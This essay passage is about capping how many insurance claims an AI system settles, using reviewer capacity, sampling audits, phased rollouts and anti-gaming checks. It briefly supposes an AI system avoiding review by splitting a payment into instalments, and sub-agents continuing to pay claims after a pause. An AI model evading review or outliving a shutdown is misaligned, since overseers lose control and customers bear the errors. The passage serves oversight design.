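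Reid and colleagues suggest responding to overload by slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. They don't say which an organisation should try first, and they don't suggest a figure for the maximum. They also want reviewers to have the power to stop an agent, cut off its access to tools, roll back its actions and switch to manual operation.

Some agents launch sub-agents to do some of their tasks, and these can keep running after the first agent has stopped. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown command reach every sub-agent, that each sub-agent have a time limit, and that the platform limit how many can run at once. Without these controls, the insurer could pause its claims agent at the volume cap while sub-agents kept paying claims.

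### A limit on total review time

Naito would limit the hours that an institution's reviewers spend on review and would also control which submissions join their queue. A verified person's submission joins directly if it is within that person's allowance and scores below a threshold for length and complexity.

Any other submission has to take a separate route, which must meet four requirements:

1. Nobody judges the submission's content before admitting it.
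2. The route takes up no reviewer time.
3. The submitter pays with a verified person's time, not with money.
4. Each submission has its own cost, so one payment cannot clear a batch.

Naito shows that a waiting room could meet all four. The submitter would show identification at an office, wait, show it again and receive a single-use code for one submission. With a base wait of two hours, a submission that scored eight times the threshold would require a 16-hour wait, which the submitter could split into several visits. Sending 100,000 AI-drafted submissions would require 100,000 waits in person, even though drafting them costs almost nothing.

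This would deter people who file many low-value submissions, but not a company with a valuable patent application. If an application is worth as much as 333 hours of a hired person's wages, as in one of Naito's examples, a wait of less than two weeks around the clock would still be worthwhile.

Naito does not recommend the waiting room, because it would be hardest on people who are disabled, poor or live far from an office, while richer applicants could pay others to wait. The identity checks would also create personal data, and long delays could breach legal duties to decide cases within a reasonable time. Naito proposes a maximum wait, hardship waivers and credits for submissions that need less review than their score implied. If only an excessive wait would keep demand within capacity, the institution should use quotas or a lottery instead. Even these would be hard to justify for courts,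 which people have a right to access.

Institutions are more likely to adopt simple quotas. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, now considers at most six applications a year from each lead researcher, according to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications*. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) explains that some researchers had submitted large numbers of applications, possibly written with AI, which could unfairly strain the review process. Naito would also start with a quota and a limit on review time. An institution would add the score only if people responded to the quota with longer submissions, and would drop the score once people had learned to evade it.

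The insurer could adopt the limit on review time, but it should not charge customers for admission. The insurer chose to automate the decision, and a customer with a damaged roof has not submitted an excessive number of claims. It could instead give its motor, home and pet departments a monthly allowance of reviewer hours each, and make any department that wanted to automate more claims pay for more reviewers.

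### Raising volume in phases

Recidiviz combines its caps of 20, 50 and 200 meetings a week with a gradual increase in the number of officers who use its tool. At first, one or two officers use it with Recidiviz staff present. Then up to five use it on their own, followed by up to ten with full caseloads. After general release, the number of officers rises to 20.

Recidiviz's reviewers grade each output as good, partial or bad, and Recidiviz uses the grades to train and test its automated reviewer. Inagaki writes that moving to the next phase "isn't a judgment call", because it depends on whether the tool meets the error thresholds.

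The early caps protect people from a bad tool, but they also slow the collection of evidence. Reviewers need to check 299 meetings without finding a serious error to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% contain one. That takes 15 weeks at 20 meetings a week, or six weeks at 50. In the third phase the threshold is stricter, but people review only 20 meetings a week. At that pace, it would take almost three years to support a limit of 0.1%. Recidiviz has not published its thresholds, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the evidence has to come from the automated reviewer.

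The insurer could gather evidence much faster. In a first phase with full review, its AI system would settle 48,000 claims a month. If reviewers who catch 75% of errors found none in one month, that would be enough to support a limit of about 0.01%.

### Calculating the insurer's cap

Suppose 2% of the insurer's claims need review before action, the insurer can tolerate 100 errors a month, its reviewers detect 75% of errors, and the sampling audit finds no errors. A million claims then require 20,000 reviews before action and about 39,900 for the audit, or about 59,900 in total.

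The insurer's 40 reviewers can do 48,000. The cap is the volume at which the two kinds of review use up their time:

*V* = (*C*/*L*)/(*b* + *m*/(*Kd*))

Here *C*/*L* is the number of reviews the staff can do, *b* is the share of claims that need review before action, *K* is the count limit and *d* is the detection rate. The multiplier *m* depends on how many errors the audit is allowed to find, and is 3.00 if it is allowed none. This gives a cap of about 800,000 claims a month. With 50 reviewers, the insurer could do 60,000 reviews and let the system settle the full million claims.

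Under a rate limit *p*, the audit stays the same size as volume grows, so the formula changes:

*V* = (*C*/*L* − *m*/(*pd*))/*b*

With a limit of 0.1%, the audit takes about 4,000 reviews. The remaining 44,000 reviews cover the high-risk 2% of 2.2 million claims. The same staff can therefore support almost three times as many claims under the rate limit as under the count limit.

Both figures are for an audit that finds no errors. An insurer that expects to find an error or two must plan a larger audit, which leaves less time for everything else.

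| Errors the audit may find | Cap with a limit of 100 errors | Cap with a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 801,000 | 2.20 million |
| 1 | 577,000 | 2.08 million |
| 2 | 462,000 | 1.98 million |
| 3 | 389,000 | 1.88 million |

Allowing three errors halves the cap under the count limit but reduces it by only about a seventh under the rate limit. The insurer has to choose the row before the audit starts.

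Other realistic assumptions also lower the cap. If the insurer uses a detection rate of 66%, the lower end of its measured range, the cap falls from 801,000 to 734,000. Keeping a tenth of reviewers' time free for busy weeks would alone reduce it from 801,000 to 721,000. Including follow-up work, which raises the time per review to 7.2 minutes, would alone reduce it to 667,000. If the insurer makes all three changes and allows one error, the cap is about 392,000 under the count limit and 1.4 million under the rate limit.

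Reviewers could supply the evidence for these volumes, but the AI system also has to be accurate enough to pass. A limit of 100 errors in 801,000 claims is an error rate of about 0.0125%, and a system would need a tenth of that rate to pass the zero-error audit about three times in four. If the system got 0.05% of claims wrong, it would reach 100 errors after 200,000 claims, and adding reviewers would not justify a higher volume. The insurer should use the lower of the caps set by its reviewers and by the system's accuracy.

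Errors that reviewers miss before action also count towards the limit. If 5% of the 20,000 high-risk decisions were wrong and reviewers caught 75% of the errors, they would miss 250, which is already more than 100. The insurer would need to have a second person review the high-risk claims, or set a separate limit for them. It should also include these claims in the audit and give them to auditors who have not seen them before.

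### Who sets the numbers and when they change

The insurer's claims department should not set the tolerance, because it benefits from higher volume while customers are harmed by wrongful refusals. A risk committee that answers to the board would be a better choice, and it should set separate limits for refusals and payments. If the insurer publishes the limits before it knows the audit results, it will find it harder to loosen them after a bad month.

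A very strict tolerance may be impossible to verify. Inagaki writes that overall improvement does not justify worse outcomes for any individual. Taken literally, this would rule out replacing a person who makes 20 serious errors with a system that makes ten, if those ten errors affect different people. Reviewers could not verify from a sample that nobody was worse off. In practice, Recidiviz sets thresholds for error rates.

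The insurer could recalculate the cap every month, and immediately after any change to the AI system, the policy wording or the risk tiers. It should lower the cap as soon as the evidence gets worse, but raise it only after the AI system has passed an audit planned in advance and reviewers have caught enough seeded errors at the new workload. It should then raise volume in steps, so that a fault that appears only at higher volume affects fewer customers.

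The insurer should set *L*, the time per review, to the shortest time at which reviewers still catch enough seeded errors, and change it only after another test. If it took *L* from last month's records instead, reviewers could raise the cap by rushing. Cutting the average review from six minutes to five would increase the number of reviews to 57,600 and the cap to 961,000. But if the detection rate fell to 50% as a result, the correct cap would be 721,000, lower than it was at six minutes.

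Software can enforce the cap by sending the AI system no more claims once the month's allowance is used up. Someone outside the claims department should have to approve any exception, with a written reason and an expiry date. A manager who can lift the cap with an email will probably do so in the first busy week.

### When more claims arrive than the cap allows

With 40 reviewers and a limit of 100 errors, the insurer has 200,000 more claims a month than its AI system may settle. The insurer could respond in several ways.

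| Response | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Make customers wait | A backlog that grows by 200,000 claims a month |
| Have claims staff decide the extra 200,000 claims | 556 claims staff, at 20 minutes a claim |
| Have claims staff decide 11,500 of the high-risk claims | 32 claims staff, at 20 minutes a claim |
| Add reviewers | 10 trained reviewers |

Adding reviewers is by far the cheapest lasting solution, but hiring and training them could take months. In the meantime, the insurer could have claims staff decide some of the high-risk claims themselves. Every claim the AI system handles takes up about a twenty-fifth of a review in audits, and a high-risk claim also takes up a full review before action. Removing one high-risk claim from the system therefore frees as much reviewer time as removing 26 ordinary ones.

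Pausing low-priority agents, as Reid and colleagues suggest, works well if people have to approve what those agents do. It frees little time for the insurer's reviewers, who rarely see low-priority claims. Under a rate limit, it would free no time because the audit would stay the same size.

All four responses are meant for cases where the AI system is working and the reviewers are merely short of time. If an audit finds too many errors, extra reviewers will not make the system more accurate. The insurer should stop the system from settling the affected type of claim and return those claims to staff or to the last version of the system that passed. The insurer has to decide in advance how many failures will trigger this, just as factories set the number of failures at which they will stop accepting goods based on samples.

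Delaying claims requires no staff, but it makes customers wait. After six months the backlog would be 1.2 million claims, and a new customer would wait about six weeks if 800,000 claims were processed a month.

Appeals for disability benefits in the United States show how serious a long queue can be. The US Government Accountability Office's *Social Security Disability* (2020) found that most people who appealed after the Social Security Administration refused them benefits waited more than a year for a final decision. Between fiscal years 2008 and 2019, 109,725 people died before receiving one, or 1.2% of those who appealed. About 48,000 filed for bankruptcy while waiting between 2014 and 2019.

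The queues remained. According to ThinkAdvisor's *30000 people died waiting on social security disability decisions in 2023* (2024), the head of the agency told senators that nearly 30,000 people had died in 2023 while waiting for decisions. He blamed backlogs and staffing close to a 50-year low. In 2024, applicants waited an average of 231 days for a first decision, and those who asked for reconsideration waited another 230.

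These figures show what can happen when an institution deals with a shortage of staff by making people wait. They do not show how many deaths or bankruptcies a faster decision would have prevented, because many of the applicants were seriously ill. They are also not evidence about AI, because people made the decisions.

The insurer can limit the harm by setting a maximum wait for each type of claim. If a small claim reached its deadline, the insurer would pay it provisionally and check it later. It would pay some invalid claims, but busy reviewers would not leave any family without shelter. After a storm, it could lift the cap on small emergency payments for a fixed number of weeks and audit them afterwards. The insurer cannot provisionally pay larger claims, such as those for rebuilding a house, so they will have to wait until someone can review them.

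### Ways round the cap

In the early 2000s, English ambulance services had to reach 75% of potentially life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and services that fell far short risked a public rating of zero stars. The target was easy to manipulate, and *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that inspectors found about a third of services had "corrected" their recorded response times.

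The inspectors found the corrections by plotting how many calls each service answered at each response time. The number should have declined fairly smoothly, but in some services it jumped just before eight minutes and dropped just after. To test whether the drop was real, they used the trend between seven and eight minutes to predict the number of calls answered between eight and nine, then compared the prediction with the actual number.

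The insurer can use the same method on its reviewers. If it requires six minutes per claim and many reviews end a few seconds after six minutes, some people are probably leaving claims open without reading them. The pattern could also have an innocent cause, as at one ambulance service where the times had spikes at every minute because staff had rounded them. Seeded errors would help the insurer tell the difference, since a reviewer who is not reading will miss them.

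Each ambulance service also decided for itself which calls were life-threatening, and the share of calls in that category varied fivefold between services. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to meet the target, although inspectors found hard evidence of this only once.

A manager at the insurer would have a similar incentive. Moving half of the high-risk claims to a lower tier would raise the cap from 801,000 to 961,000 without adding reviewers. The insurer should be suspicious if the high-risk share falls while the mix of claims stays the same, or if payments cluster just below the amount that triggers review. The risk committee can define the tiers, and the insurer can sample more heavily just below each threshold and ask auditors to assign a tier to each sampled claim without seeing the original tier. These measures will not settle cases where reasonable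 people disagree about the risk.

Splitting a claim can have the same effect. If payments above $10,000 need review, the AI system could avoid review by paying for a $12,000 repair in two instalments of $6,000. Counting each claim as several decisions can also make the error rate look lower. If the system gets 1,000 of a million claims wrong, its error rate is 0.1%. But if the insurer counted five decisions in every claim (cover, cause, fraud, amount and payment), it could report 1,000 errors in five million decisions, or 0.02%. The insurer can prevent both problems by grouping all payments for the same customer and event, and counting the final outcome as one decision. The cap should also cover all of the insurer's AI agents together, or a department could double its volume by starting a second agent.

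Seeded errors may be too easy to spot, or reviewers may know when to expect them. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had this problem when local staff tried to smuggle forbidden items past airport screeners as a test. In 2015 a contractor ran the same tests and the screeners did worse. GAO's *Aviation Security* reports that TSA concluded its earlier pass rates probably overstated the screeners' performance, partly because local airports had difficulty keeping the tests secret.

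TSA responded by having headquarters teams repeat some of the local tests. According to GAO's *TSA Covert Testing*, TSA treats a large gap between the two results as a sign that the local tests are poor, and it began to include the gap in managers' performance evaluations. Local airports also had to vary the timing of tests and could no longer recruit testers from their own staff. In 2017 and 2018, the two sets of results were close enough for checked baggage but still too far apart for passenger checkpoints.

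The insurer could have an outside team write and plant half of its seeded errors. Suppose reviewers caught 85 of the 100 errors the claims department planted and 65 of the 100 the outside team planted. That difference is too large to be due to chance. An 85% detection rate gives a cap of 869,000, while 65% gives 726,000. The insurer should use the lower cap until it can explain the gap. But outsiders cannot plant types of error that nobody has discovered, and there is no complete remedy for those.

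The ambulance target was still worth having. Inspectors estimated that the worst corrections added at most 6% to a service's reported performance, while real improvements were as large as 20%. The target's weaknesses are a reason to check the numbers behind a cap, but they don't by themselves rule one out.

### Competitors without a cap

Naito warns that applicants may leave an institution that limits submissions for one that does not, but the proposal does not cover coordination between institutions. An insurer faces a similar risk because its customers can switch to a competitor.

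The cost of review alone is unlikely to drive them away. If reviewers cost $60 an hour, the 6,000 hours needed for a million claims under the limit of 100 errors would cost $360,000 a month, or 36 cents a claim. Reviewing every claim would cost $6 a claim, which could matter for cheap policies with many small claims.

Delay is the greater disadvantage because customers notice whether an insurer pays in five minutes or six weeks, but can't easily see how often it wrongly refuses claims. A competitor without a cap could therefore win customers even if its decisions were worse. The insurer can reduce this risk by hiring reviewers before it expands, so the cap rarely delays claims. It could also publish its error limits and audit results, although customers may not read them.

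A regulator could remove the competitive disadvantage of capping volume by holding every insurer to the same error limits and audits. It would have to define the risk tiers and plant some of the test errors itself, or insurers would compete by making their own tests easier. Without such a rule, an insurer that cannot hire enough reviewers has to lose some customers or raise its cap without the evidence to support it.
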